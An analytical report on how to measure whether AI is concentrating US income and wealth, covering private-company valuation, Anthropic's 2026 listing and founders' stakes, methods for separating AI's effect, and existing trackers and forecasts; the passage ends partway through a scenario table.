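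Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this overstatement in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), using 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read the companies' legal filings to find the rights of each class of shares, and modeled how much each class would receive if the company listed, was sold or failed. They then solved for the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid. Reported valuations were on average 48% above this fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%, so they were worth about 64% of the headline price. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

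In 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each, giving it a post-money valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers a 20% return if it listed. A year later it listed at $9. Square had to give those investors extra shares worth about $93 million, at the expense of its other shareholders.

Private valuations are also often out of date. In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Vikas Agarwal, Brad Barber and colleagues found that mutual funds changed their valuations of private companies only once every two and a half quarters on average, then made large changes when a company raised new money. For a company that grows as fast as an AI developer, using an old price could easily cause a larger error than ignoring the difference between share classes.

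Gornall and Strebulaev's average implies a 36% discount, which is probably too large for Anthropic in the months before its listing. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company lists, so their extra rights lose most of their value as a listing approaches. These rights also matter less once the shares are worth far more than investors paid for them. The discount is more suitable for a young developer whose investors are unsure it will survive.

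### How official balance sheets value closely held companies

The international standard for national accounts allows several methods for valuing unlisted shares, including recent transaction prices, book value and comparisons with listed companies. The Federal Reserve values closely held US corporations mainly by comparison. It calculates the ratio of market value to measures such as revenue for listed companies in the same industry, applies that ratio to the closely held companies and subtracts 25% because closely held shares are hard to sell. For partnerships and other unincorporated businesses, it subtracts debts from assets.

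These methods suit a family-owned chain of car dealers better than an AI developer, because investors in AI pay for expected future revenue. In February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about 42 times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. If listed software companies were worth eight times their revenue, the comparison method would have given Anthropic a value of $54 billion, a seventh of its post-money valuation. Counting assets would give an even lower figure, since a developer's models and staff hardly appear among its recorded assets.

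### Working backward from taxed income

Tax returns show the income from an asset but not its value. Economists who estimate wealth from them use the capitalization method:

estimated wealth = taxable income from an asset / assumed rate of return

For example, $200 of interest on a bond that pays 5% implies that the bond is worth $4,000, as Equitable Growth explains. In a 2016 paper, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman applied the method to a century of US tax data, assuming that rich and poor people earned the same return on each type of asset. They estimated that the top 0.1%'s share of wealth rose from 7% in 1978 to 22% in 2012.

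Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick showed that this assumption greatly affects the estimates. They found that wealthier people earn higher returns, so a given income implies less wealth. Interest of $1 million implies $100 million of wealth at a return of 1%, but only $20 million at 5%. Using returns that varied between groups, they estimated that the top 0.1%'s share of wealth rose from 7% in 1978 to 14% in 2016, about half the rise estimated earlier.

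Saez and Zucman have since revised their method. Equitable Growth reports that the two teams now mostly agree on how much wealth was needed to enter the top 1% or 0.1% in 2016. They still disagree about the top 0.01%, where most AI founders would be.

Better estimates of returns cannot help when a company pays no dividends, because its founder has no dividend income to report and zero divided by any rate of return is zero. Both teams adjust their estimates to match the Federal Reserve's balance sheets, so the national total still includes the founder's wealth, but it is attributed to people who do report dividends, such as a retiree with shares in an electric utility. Some versions also use realized gains, but these depend on when the founder sells. Researchers can correct only the largest errors with the Forbes list.

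Estate tax returns avoid this problem because they list the assets themselves. But they cover only people who have died, and Congress has raised the exemption so high that few estates now file them. The Nordic countries' wealth registers are much better, but the United States has nothing similar.

### A founder with 10% of a $100 billion company

In this example, a founder owns 10% of an AI company that has just raised money at a post-money valuation of $100 billion. The company has annual revenue of $2.5 billion and pays no dividends. The founder also earns $400,000 a year in interest on savings. The last column shows the case where the company lists soon afterward and the stock market values it at exactly $100 billion.

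| Method | Calculation | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money price | 10% × $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Discounted ordinary shares | $10 billion / 1.56 | $6.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Comparison with listed companies | 10% × $2.5 billion × 8 × 0.75 | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Capitalized income | $400,000 / 0.04 | $10 million | $10 million |

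The first three methods value only the stake, while the last measures only the savings. A stock market listing improves every method except the last.

Before the listing, a sensible estimate is $6.4 billion to $10 billion. The top is more likely if a listing is close, and the bottom if the company could still fail.

### A listing as a break in the data

In the second and third rows of the table, the founder's measured wealth jumps by $3.6 billion and $8.5 billion on the day of the listing, although investors' opinion of the company has not changed. An analyst who saw only the data could mistake either jump for a sudden concentration of returns.

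Anthropic's founders also had a real gain. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company. The table shows the value of the average holding, 241 million shares, at four prices.

| Valuation | Price per share | Average founder's stake |
|---|---|---|
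| Spring 2026 round, with the ordinary-share discount | $37.76 | $9.1 billion |
| Spring 2026 round, full price | $58.90 | $14.2 billion |
| Offer price, November 19 | $83.00 | $20.0 billion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $23.4 billion |

If their stakes are valued at the full private price, about 60% of each founder's fortune at the first day's close already existed in the spring. Only $3.4 billion of it came from that day's trading. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) nevertheless says the founders "instantly" joined the richest Americans. According to Cameron, they had probably all been billionaires since the 2025 funding rounds.

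The ownership table omits the exercise prices of the options counted among the founders' shares, which makes their stakes look slightly too large. It also credits Dario Amodei, the chief executive, with 4.6 million shares that he votes but has already given to charitable funds. Those shares were worth almost $450 million at the first day's close. The founders intend to give away 80% of their holdings, so their measured wealth could later fall steeply even if Anthropic's owners as a whole were still gaining.

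The Federal Reserve's wealth data for the fourth quarter of 2026 could contain a similar jump. If Fed staff had been valuing Anthropic at eight times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, then subtracting 25%, they would have valued the company at about $410 billion. It was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The data could then show more than $1 trillion of additional corporate value in a single quarter, though part of it belongs to companies such as Amazon and was already reflected in their share prices.

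Analysts can best handle such a break by revising their estimates for earlier years. Once a company publishes its share count and the prices of its earlier rounds, they can assign the gain to the years in which investors first paid for it. This improves the historical record, but an earlier warning has to rely on funding rounds as they happen.

The accounts of publicly listed investors can give some information about a private company's value between funding rounds. Amazon attributed a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter "primarily" to its preferred stock in Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Outsiders could therefore learn of the rise in Anthropic's value long before the company published its own accounts.

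### Are the best AI returns closed to ordinary savers?

Trammell and Patel argue that small savers are largely shut out of private AI companies. When they wrote in December 2025, an American could not buy xAI directly in a 401(k) retirement plan, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. They attribute this to the secret technology that makes up much of an AI company's value. Large investors can pay to inspect it privately, but small ones cannot, and the company would lose its advantage if it published the details. Small savers therefore offer less for the shares, and the company stays private for longer. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue as technology makes up more of companies' value. They add that companies in a very unequal society would have little reason to list, because ordinary people would have too little money to make listing worthwhile.

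Events in 2026 have so far contradicted that forecast. Within a year of the essay, both xAI's owner and Anthropic were publicly traded. Building AI is so expensive that developers still want money from stock market investors, and OpenAI's difficulty in raising $30 billion suggests that private investors' funds are limited.

But ordinary savers gained access late. Sound Ventures, an investment firm, turned $435 million into a stake worth around $7 billion, a sixteenfold gain. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors. Those shares were worth at most $16 billion, or about 1% of the company. Investors who bought in the offering at $83 made 17% on the first day, while those who had to wait for the opening trade at $111.50 had lost 13% by the close.

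Many savers had indirectly owned a little of Anthropic for years, because almost every US index fund owns shares in two of its investors, Amazon and Google. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists both among the investors that gained most from the listing. However, a stake this small hardly changes a saver's wealth. Even if Amazon were worth only $2 trillion, its $12.3 billion gain would be 0.6% of its value, or $60 for someone with $10,000 of Amazon shares.

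Pension funds can have a more direct stake, because they are among the usual backers of venture capital firms such as Menlo and Lightspeed, whose stakes in Anthropic were worth about $25 billion each after its debut. The firms' partners typically keep around a fifth of the profit, and the backers divide the rest. A teacher with a traditional pension may still gain nothing, because the benefit is fixed and a good investment mainly reduces what the employer or taxpayers must contribute. Mutual funds pass gains on directly to their investors, but US rules limit most of them to holding 15% of their assets in investments that are hard to sell.

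Trammell and Patel are therefore right that direct access to the fastest growth was very unequal, although "closed" is too strong a word. Indirect ownership gives many people a small part of the gains, but most of the gains it spreads go to people who already own a lot of stock.

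## How can AI's effect be separated from other causes?

US income and wealth were becoming more concentrated long before generative AI, so a record in 2026 is weak evidence of an AI effect. The labor share fell by about eight points between 2000 and 2022. The top 0.1%'s share of wealth roughly doubled between 1978 and 2016, even on the lower of the two main estimates from tax data. To attribute a change to AI, an analyst needs to estimate what would have happened without AI. Several methods can produce that estimate, but each depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

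### Rival explanations of the falling labor share

Economists have blamed the fall in labor's share of income on globalization, weaker unions and cheaper equipment, among other causes (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025). That paper, *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, cites work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who attribute about half of the global fall since the 1980s to cheaper investment goods, largely a result of computers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites 2015 research by Matthew Rognlie that instead emphasizes housing and markups.

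| Explanation | How it lowers the labor share | What could distinguish it from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Companies move labor-intensive work abroad | The fall is largest in industries that compete with imports |
| Weaker unions | Workers win a smaller part of profits | The fall is largest where union membership dropped |
| Housing income | Rents add to capital income | The BEA ratio falls, but the BLS share, which excludes owner-occupied housing, does not |
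| Older automation | Machines and ordinary software replace workers | The fall starts before 2022 and affects routine jobs most |
| Market power | Prices rise relative to costs | Profits rise without much extra investment |
| Hiring cuts after the pandemic | Companies that hired too many people grow without adding staff | The fall affects overstaffed companies whether or not they use AI |

These explanations overlap, and their estimated contributions can add up to more than the whole fall, so an analyst can't subtract them and attribute the rest to AI. AI can also prolong the effect of another cause. For example, a company might stop hiring in 2023 to save money, then find in 2026 that AI agents let it manage without the staff it didn't hire.

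### Did the recent productivity gains predate AI?

In the second quarter of 2026, US output grew 1.7% with only 0.3% more hours of work, while profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes these gains mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline after the post-pandemic hiring spree, and capital spending, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. But he expects AI to favor large companies, and thinks the labor share could fall below 50%.

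The best evidence against Daco comes from individual firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% at European firms, without job losses. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, also finds productivity gains.

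A larger survey supports Daco. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact from it over the previous three years. The surveys are compatible. If all firms were the same size, and AI did nothing at 80% of them and raised productivity by 5% at the rest, the average gain would be 1%, which is less than US output per hour usually grows in a single year.

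Daco is therefore probably right about most of the gains up to mid-2026. His argument fits the third-quarter jump in output per hour less well, because gradual causes such as older automation do not easily explain a sudden acceleration, although a surge in demand could. Productivity figures also do not show who benefits. In Aldasoro and colleagues' study, workers at the firms that adopted AI earned higher wages.

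### A break from a forecast

One way to look for an AI effect is to forecast a series as if AI did not exist, record the forecast, and compare it with the actual figures. The labor share fell eight points in 22 years, an average of 0.36 points a year. At that pace, it would have fallen from 55.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to about 54.9% by the third quarter of 2026. The published figure was 52.7%, 2.2 points lower.

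That gap shrinks to 1.2 points if the same trend starts from 54.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Nobody recorded this forecast in advance, which leaves room to choose the more striking answer. Committing to a method beforehand would prevent that. The forecast also needs a margin of error based on how badly the same method missed in earlier years. Even a clear break from the forecast would show when the labor share changed but wouldn't identify AI as the cause, because tariffs rose during the same period and also lower the published share.

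### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Economists can also compare industries, regions or firms that AI affects to different degrees. They measure exposure before the technology arrives, for example as the share of a firm's payroll in occupations whose work AI can perform. Suppose the labor share falls from 60% to 56% in highly exposed industries and from 60% to 58% in the others. A recession would affect both groups, so economists would attribute only the extra two-percentage-point fall in the exposed industries to AI.

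The key assumption, as *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains, is that without generative AI, more exposed firms would have changed in the same way as others in their industry. Researchers can check whether the groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, but it is harder to rule out another cause that arrived at the same time. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that AI use across sectors has a correlation of 0.92 with cloud computing and 0.90 with specialized software, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing sectors therefore can't separate AI's effect from that of digital technology in general.

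Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not is even riskier. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), listed companies with more accumulated research, software and organizational spending per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. These companies might have pulled ahead of their rivals even without AI.

Narrower measures of AI exposure and precise dates help separate AI's effect from other causes. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payments by US firms to track their spending on online freelancers and AI providers from 2021 to 2025, so it covers both the labor that AI might replace and the AI itself. It compares firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT's release with firms that did not. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses the release of AI agents as its dividing date. Firms' exposure to agents was clearly related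 to the growth of their job postings six and nine months later. Broader measures of how far AI overlaps with a firm's occupations added little once the researchers included exposure to agents. Because the result is specific to agents, general digital adoption is a less likely explanation.

Even a well-designed comparison misses effects that reach every group. If laid-off programmers look for work in less exposed industries and push down pay there, AI has lowered wages in the comparison group too, and the comparison understates AI's effect. If exposed firms take customers from less exposed ones, the comparison can overstate the effect on the whole economy.

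### AI patents and labor shares in Europe

Minniti and colleagues studied 273 European regions from 2000 to 2017 and asked whether the labor share fell more where AI patents per worker grew more. They compared each region with its own past and removed changes common to all regions in a given year. They also accounted for productivity, equipment, research spending and other patents.

They report that a doubling of AI patents per worker lowers the labor share by 0.5% to 1.6% of its value, so a labor share of 52% would fall by about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Their equations use logarithms, so an exact doubling implies a smaller fall, of roughly 0.35% to 1.1%. A later column by Minniti, Prettner and colleagues (2026), *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, covers 238 regions in 21 countries and gives the same numbers as percentage points, which almost doubles the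 effect. The paper's version is more reliable.

The paper attributes to AI a fall of between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points over the whole period. This small total is only a rough estimate, because the calculation appears to divide by the average labor share when it should multiply by it.

Unlike AI patents, patents in other digital technologies were associated with a higher labor share, so AI patents were not simply a stand-in for digital innovation. The researchers also tested the superstar explanation by adding the share of each region's AI patents held by the four largest patent holders. The AI effect remained for medium- and high-skilled workers.

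However, the patent database assigns each patent to the applicant's region, not to the places where people use the invention. A region with many headquarters may therefore collect both the patents and the profits, and its labor share could fall without AI replacing anyone there. The median region had fewer than one AI patent per million workers, and the data end five years before ChatGPT.

The effect was also slow. The labor share closed only about a fifth of the gap to its new long-run level each year, so half of the adjustment took roughly three years.

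In a follow-up study of European regions, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) find that AI lowered the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7% on average. AI could therefore reduce both the labor share and wage gaps, and the Gini coefficient might not rise.

### Industry and firm studies disagree

Makridis and Johnston, writing in ProMarket in 2026, used US data from 2017 to 2024. They measured each industry's exposure to AI in each state from the occupations it employed before the pandemic. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation raised output by about 10% and total wages by 4.8%. If wages start at 60% of output, that wage increase equals about 2.9% of the original output (0.6 × 4.8%). Dividing this by the 10% rise in output gives their estimate that 29% of the gains went to labor.

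Their figures imply that the labor share falls from 60% to 57.2% (60% × 1.048 / 1.10). This is a fall of about three percentage points, or 5% of the original share, not the five percentage points they describe.

The bigger problem is that the effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes code. But Copilot was available only as a limited preview in 2021, and the pandemic's shift to remote work and online services could have helped the same programmer-heavy workplaces. *Execution and Evaluation* also found no link between an industry's earlier use of AI and later employment in the jobs most exposed to it.

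*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, a study of listed Chinese companies, reports the opposite result. A 10-percentage-point rise in its measure of AI intensity was associated with a labor share 2.3 percentage points higher, or about 17% of the sample average. Those figures imply an average labor share of only 14%, far below any national figure, so the study probably divides pay by something larger than value added, such as sales. It also measures AI use from the text of annual reports and regulatory documents, and companies can write about AI without using it much.

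Even if the Chinese result were exactly right, the national labor share could still be falling, because customers could be moving to superstar firms.

### Splitting the gains by company

Share prices and company accounts make it possible to work backward from the gains. A group's total gain on its shares is a sum over companies:

gain = Σ (group's stake in a company × change in the company's value)

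Suppose the top 0.1% gains $1 trillion in a quarter and owns 30% of a set of AI companies, whose combined value rises from $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion. That stake accounts for $450 billion of the group's gain. But if the whole market rose by 10%, the AI companies might have gained $500 billion without any news about AI. Only the companies' other $1 trillion exceeded the market's rise, and the group's share of it was $300 billion.

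This calculation works best for a company such as Anthropic that sells only AI. For Google or Microsoft, an analyst must decide how much of the gain to credit to AI, and share price movements on the day of an AI announcement help only partly. The calculation should also include companies that lose value because of AI. If an AI agent makes a software company's product unnecessary, the same wealthy investors may own both companies, and their net gain will be smaller than their gain from the AI company alone.

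The split shows the source of a gain much more directly than a national labor share can. But it depends on knowing who owns each company, and public filings cover founders and large investors far better than employees.

### What automation should do to several series at once

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, model automation as machines taking over tasks from workers. Companies then want more capital, and savers supply it only if they earn a higher return. In the simplest version of the model,

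r = ρ + p × σ × α

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune, σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and α is the capital share after depreciation. The researchers set p at 4.5% and σ at 2. With those values, a rise in α from 20% to 30% permanently raises the return by 0.9 percentage points.

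A higher return lets fortunes grow faster before their owners lose them, so the smallest and richest groups gain most. In a Pareto distribution, the pattern the model produces at the top, the richest fraction q of people receives a share of roughly q^(1 − η). Here η measures inequality within the top group. A fuller version of the model, with risky investments, attributes the entire fall in the US labor share between 1980 and 2014 to automation. In that version η rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which implies these income shares:

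| Group | η = 0.54 | η = 0.65 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 12.0% | 20.0% | 1.7 times |
| Top 0.1% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 2.1 times |
| Top 0.01% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 2.8 times |

Very little of this comes directly from the higher capital share. With ownership distributed as it was in 1980, a one-percentage-point rise in the capital share adds only about 0.07 percentage points to the top 1%'s income share. The rest comes from ownership becoming more concentrated.

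The model therefore predicts a combination of a falling labor share, a rising return on business capital, and a widening gap between that return and the interest on safe bonds. It also predicts that average wages stagnate, while capital grows only 15% relative to output. Total incomes in the bottom half fall by 5% to 10%, and those of the top 0.1% rise by 55%.

This combination is better evidence than any one series, but other causes can produce much of it. Moll and colleagues note that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on top wealth as automation if they raised capital's after-tax share by the same amount. Only wage inequality and broader measures such as investment would differ. In standard theory, a company with more market power restricts output and invests less, while automation encourages investment.

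By that test, the data for 2026 fit automation better than market power alone. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. But companies buy equipment before it earns anything, so heavy investment could also reflect mistaken optimism.

The model can't be used to prove that automation caused the earlier fall in the labor share, because it is calibrated on that assumption. Its distribution also changes too slowly. If 4.5% of households lose their fortunes each year, a fortune lasts 22 years on average. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that top incomes rose much faster than their model can explain, and suggest that persistent differences in investors' returns, or changes in asset prices, could account for the difference. A jump in top wealth shares within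 a year, like the one in 2025 and 2026, must come mainly from share prices, which the model leaves out.

AI could also widen pay gaps without lowering the labor share. In the competitive version of Jackson and Kanik's model, no separate capital earns income, so the labor share stays at 100% even while the pay of AI's builders outgrows everyone else's. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower household consumption, depending partly on how widely people own the resulting profits. A rough test using US data puts the country near the boundary between the two.

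### Two earlier booms

The technology boom of 1995 to 2001 and the stock market rise of 2020 and 2021 show how the main series behaved when share prices rose sharply without generative AI.

| Series | 1995 to 2001 | 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | The Nasdaq index rose almost sevenfold by March 2000, then fell 78% | The S&P 500 more than doubled from its low in March 2020, then fell 19% in 2022 |
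| Profits | Peaked as a share of GDP in 1997, then fell | Fell in early 2020, then surged |
| Labor share | Rose to a high around 2000 | Rose in 2020, then fell |
| Top 1% income share, with realized gains | About 15% in 1995, 21.5% in 2000 and 17% in 2002 | 20.1% in 2019, 26.3% in 2021 and 22.4% in 2022 |
| Census Gini | 0.450 in 1995, 0.462 in 2000 and 0.466 in 2001 | 0.484 in 2019, 0.494 in 2021 and 0.488 in 2022 |

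(The top income shares in the two columns come from different series, so only the changes within each column are comparable.)

Share prices were the earliest sign of rising top fortunes in both periods, and then they fell. Top income shares also rose and then fell, but the figures were published too late to be useful at the time. The long-running series that Piketty and Saez published in an academic journal in 2003 ended in 1998, two years before the boom peaked. The Gini moved least, and it rose again in 2001 after share prices had crashed.

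The labor share rose in the late 1990s because unemployment fell to around 4%, which pushed up wages, and because the stock options that technology workers exercised counted as pay. Roytburg reports Daco's account of the decade, in which a few leading companies invested first and took the early gains, and wages rose later as cheaper software spread through the economy. An analyst who relied on the labor share in 2000 would have concluded that workers were gaining on owners, just before the share began its eight-point fall.

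In 2020 the labor share rose because output and profits fell faster than total pay as businesses closed. By 2021 profits had recovered and the share was falling again.

In 2026, unlike in 2000, profits are rising faster than GDP and the labor share is falling while share prices climb. A stock market bubble alone would not explain all three, but the same combination appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT. The top 1%'s share of reported income fell back the following year, while employees' share of gross domestic income had still not recovered by 2024. A change that lasts after share prices fall is therefore better evidence of lasting concentration than several series moving together during a boom. The 2026 changes cannot be judged this way until share prices fall.

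## What do existing trackers and forecasts cover?

Trackers and forecasts published in 2026 cover the split of income between workers and owners, but none follows a group smaller than the richest 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates twelve economic series for signs of an AI-driven transformation, but none of them measures inequality between people. A survey of economists and a set of scenarios from the Anthropic Institute give figures for 2030 that analysts can check against later data. The institute's extreme scenario would be the first to stand out, because its labor share falls steeply during 2027.

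### Stanford's three dashboards

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced the AI Economic Indicators, a free public platform, on June 10. The first research note, the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), describes three dashboards. The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of how many people and firms use AI. The Canaries Dashboard tracks monthly employment at 25,000 firms, using records from the payroll company ADP. The Transformation Tracker, which the lab first called the Takeoff Tracker, covers the whole economy.

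The Canaries Dashboard is fast, but it covers jobs, not ownership. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. These losses are too small to move the national labor share much, because workers of that age made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. Even if they all worked in the most exposed occupations and earned average pay, the 5.8-point gap between the two growth rates would remove only about 0.4% of total wages a year. With output unchanged, that would lower the labor share by about 0.2 points a year.

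### From Nordhaus's tests to twelve indicators

The macroeconomic tracker builds on a 2021 paper in which William Nordhaus asked whether information technology and AI would push the economy past a point after which growth would keep accelerating. He concluded that this point was not near and proposed six tests for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains why the tracker uses only three of them.

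| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labor | No | Hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | |
| The capital share rises | Yes | |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Could move either way |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Yes | |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | No | No regular data |

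The fourth test is ambiguous because companies may build data centers years before the data centers add much to output. Capital would then grow faster than output at first and slower later.

The lab added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and two "network-adjusted" capital shares, which count capital's income at every stage of the supply chain. Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It buys $80 of chips, pays its own workers $10 and keeps $10 for its owners. The chipmaker has no suppliers and pays $20 to workers and $60 to owners. Capital receives half of the server company's own value added, but $70 of the $100 the customer spends, so its network-adjusted share is 70%. If that share approached 100%, machines would be producing machines with almost no paid labor.

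Three of the twelve series bear directly on concentration: the national capital share, the network-adjusted share for electronics, and the highest network-adjusted share in any industry. Real interest rates bear on it less directly, because the tracker includes only the safe rate. In the automation model of Moll and colleagues, the gap between the return on business capital and the interest rate on safe bonds widens.

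### How a series earns a "strong" rating

A growth rate has no upper limit, but a share cannot exceed 100%. The lab therefore converts each share with the logit function:

logit = ln(share / (1 − share))

On this scale, a rise from 40% to 45% counts as 0.20 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75. The lab then takes four steps:

1. It fits a straight trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and models how long departures from the trend tend to last.
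2. It simulates many artificial histories from that model and refits the trend to each, to allow for uncertainty about the trend itself.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the series had stayed around its 2010 trend level.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones.

A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

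The third step matters most for interpreting the ratings, because it means a statistic can earn a strong rating even if nothing changed when generative AI arrived. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997, and its normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of one point. The threshold for strong evidence is then about 1.6 points above the 2010 level. The share passes it around 2016 and would earn a strong rating in every later year, although its growth never changed. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too.

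| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labor productivity and total factor productivity; both network-adjusted capital shares; primary energy consumption |

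Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates two of its twelve series strong, four mild and six neutral. The only change since May is that real interest rates moved from neutral to mild. If all twelve series had merely fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 would still rate mild or strong by chance, and about 0.6 would rate strong. Both strong series were already rising long before ChatGPT, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

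The July reading also does not include the labor share's fall to 52.9% in the second quarter, which the BLS first published in August. Averaging over a year slows the tracker further. If the capital share rose by one point and stayed there, the average would rise by only a quarter of a point after one quarter.

The tracker has no series for top incomes, top wealth, profits, share prices or market concentration, so its ratings would be the same whether a small group of founders or the country's pension funds owned the new capital.

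### What economists expect for the richest 10%

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about inequality between households in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

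The respondents made forecasts for three scenarios, which describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Each scenario covers software, research, creative work and robots, but the software tasks give a good idea of how the scenarios differ. The last two columns give the economists' median forecasts for the richest 10%'s share of US household wealth, which was 71.2% in 2023.

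| Scenario | Freelance software work AI can do | Economists' probability | Top 10% share, 2030 | Top 10% share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelancer | 14.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| All things considered | | | 73.2% | 75.0% |

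These are modest changes. The share reached 73.2% in 2013 and 2014, so the overall forecast for 2030 would only match that earlier peak. The rapid scenario's 80% also has a precedent, in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Superforecasters expect a smaller change, with the share at 75.0% in 2050 under rapid progress.

The 14% is probably out of date, because AI has advanced so much since the survey closed. But even a large change of opinion would hardly affect the wealth forecast. If the probability of rapid progress rose to 50% and the other two scenarios kept their relative probabilities, averaging the scenarios would raise the 2030 forecast by only about 0.8 percentage points. The economists' overall range for 2030 is much wider, from 69% at the 10th percentile to 78% at the 90th, so a figure of 75% would not establish that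 the rapid scenario had arrived.

The data needed to check the forecast will also arrive late. When the survey began in October 2025, the newest figure available was for 2023. With the same delay, the figure for 2030 would not yet be available in October 2031.

The larger problem is that a top 10% share, like the Palma ratio, cannot show concentration within the top 10%. If AI moved $5 trillion of wealth from the rest of that group to the richest 0.1%, their share would rise from about 15% to almost 18%, but the top 10% share would not change. The top 10% share also responds weakly to new wealth. With total household wealth at $186 trillion, the top 10% would have to gain about $6.7 trillion, while everyone else gained nothing, to raise its share by one point.

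### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 but assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. The researchers published it in September through the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, an AI developer whose value depends on how much people expect AI to change the economy. They state that the views are their own. The equations are mostly standard, and anyone can change the inputs in an online tool, but the researchers chose the 2030 inputs themselves and took some starting values from data on the use of Anthropic's Claude.

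In the model, AI either helps a worker with a task or takes it over. Suppose a company pays a clerk $100 to process a batch of invoices, and AI can do it for $95. The company saves $5, but its payroll falls by $100, and $95 goes to the owners of capital. Automation can therefore lower labor's share of income a lot even when it adds little to output.

Two other forces matter. Tasks complement each other, so as automated work gets cheaper, a larger part of spending goes to the work that people still do. This protects the labor share. But if companies cannot build data centers fast enough, the cost of renting capital rises and its owners collect more. For small changes,

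percentage fall in labor share ≈ (1 − ρ)A − (1 − σ)Ag + (1 − σ)(K/L)R

where A is the percentage of work that AI automates, ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated task, g is the productivity gain in logarithms, K/L is capital income divided by labor income, and R is the percentage rise in the rental cost. The elasticity σ, set at 0.5, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. In the substantial scenario A is 9%, ρ is 0.25, g is 0.45, K/L is 40/60 and R is about 4.5%. The three terms are 6.75%, 2.0% and 1.5%, so the labor share falls by about 6.2% of its value, from 60% to roughly 56%.

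| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI performs or assists in 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
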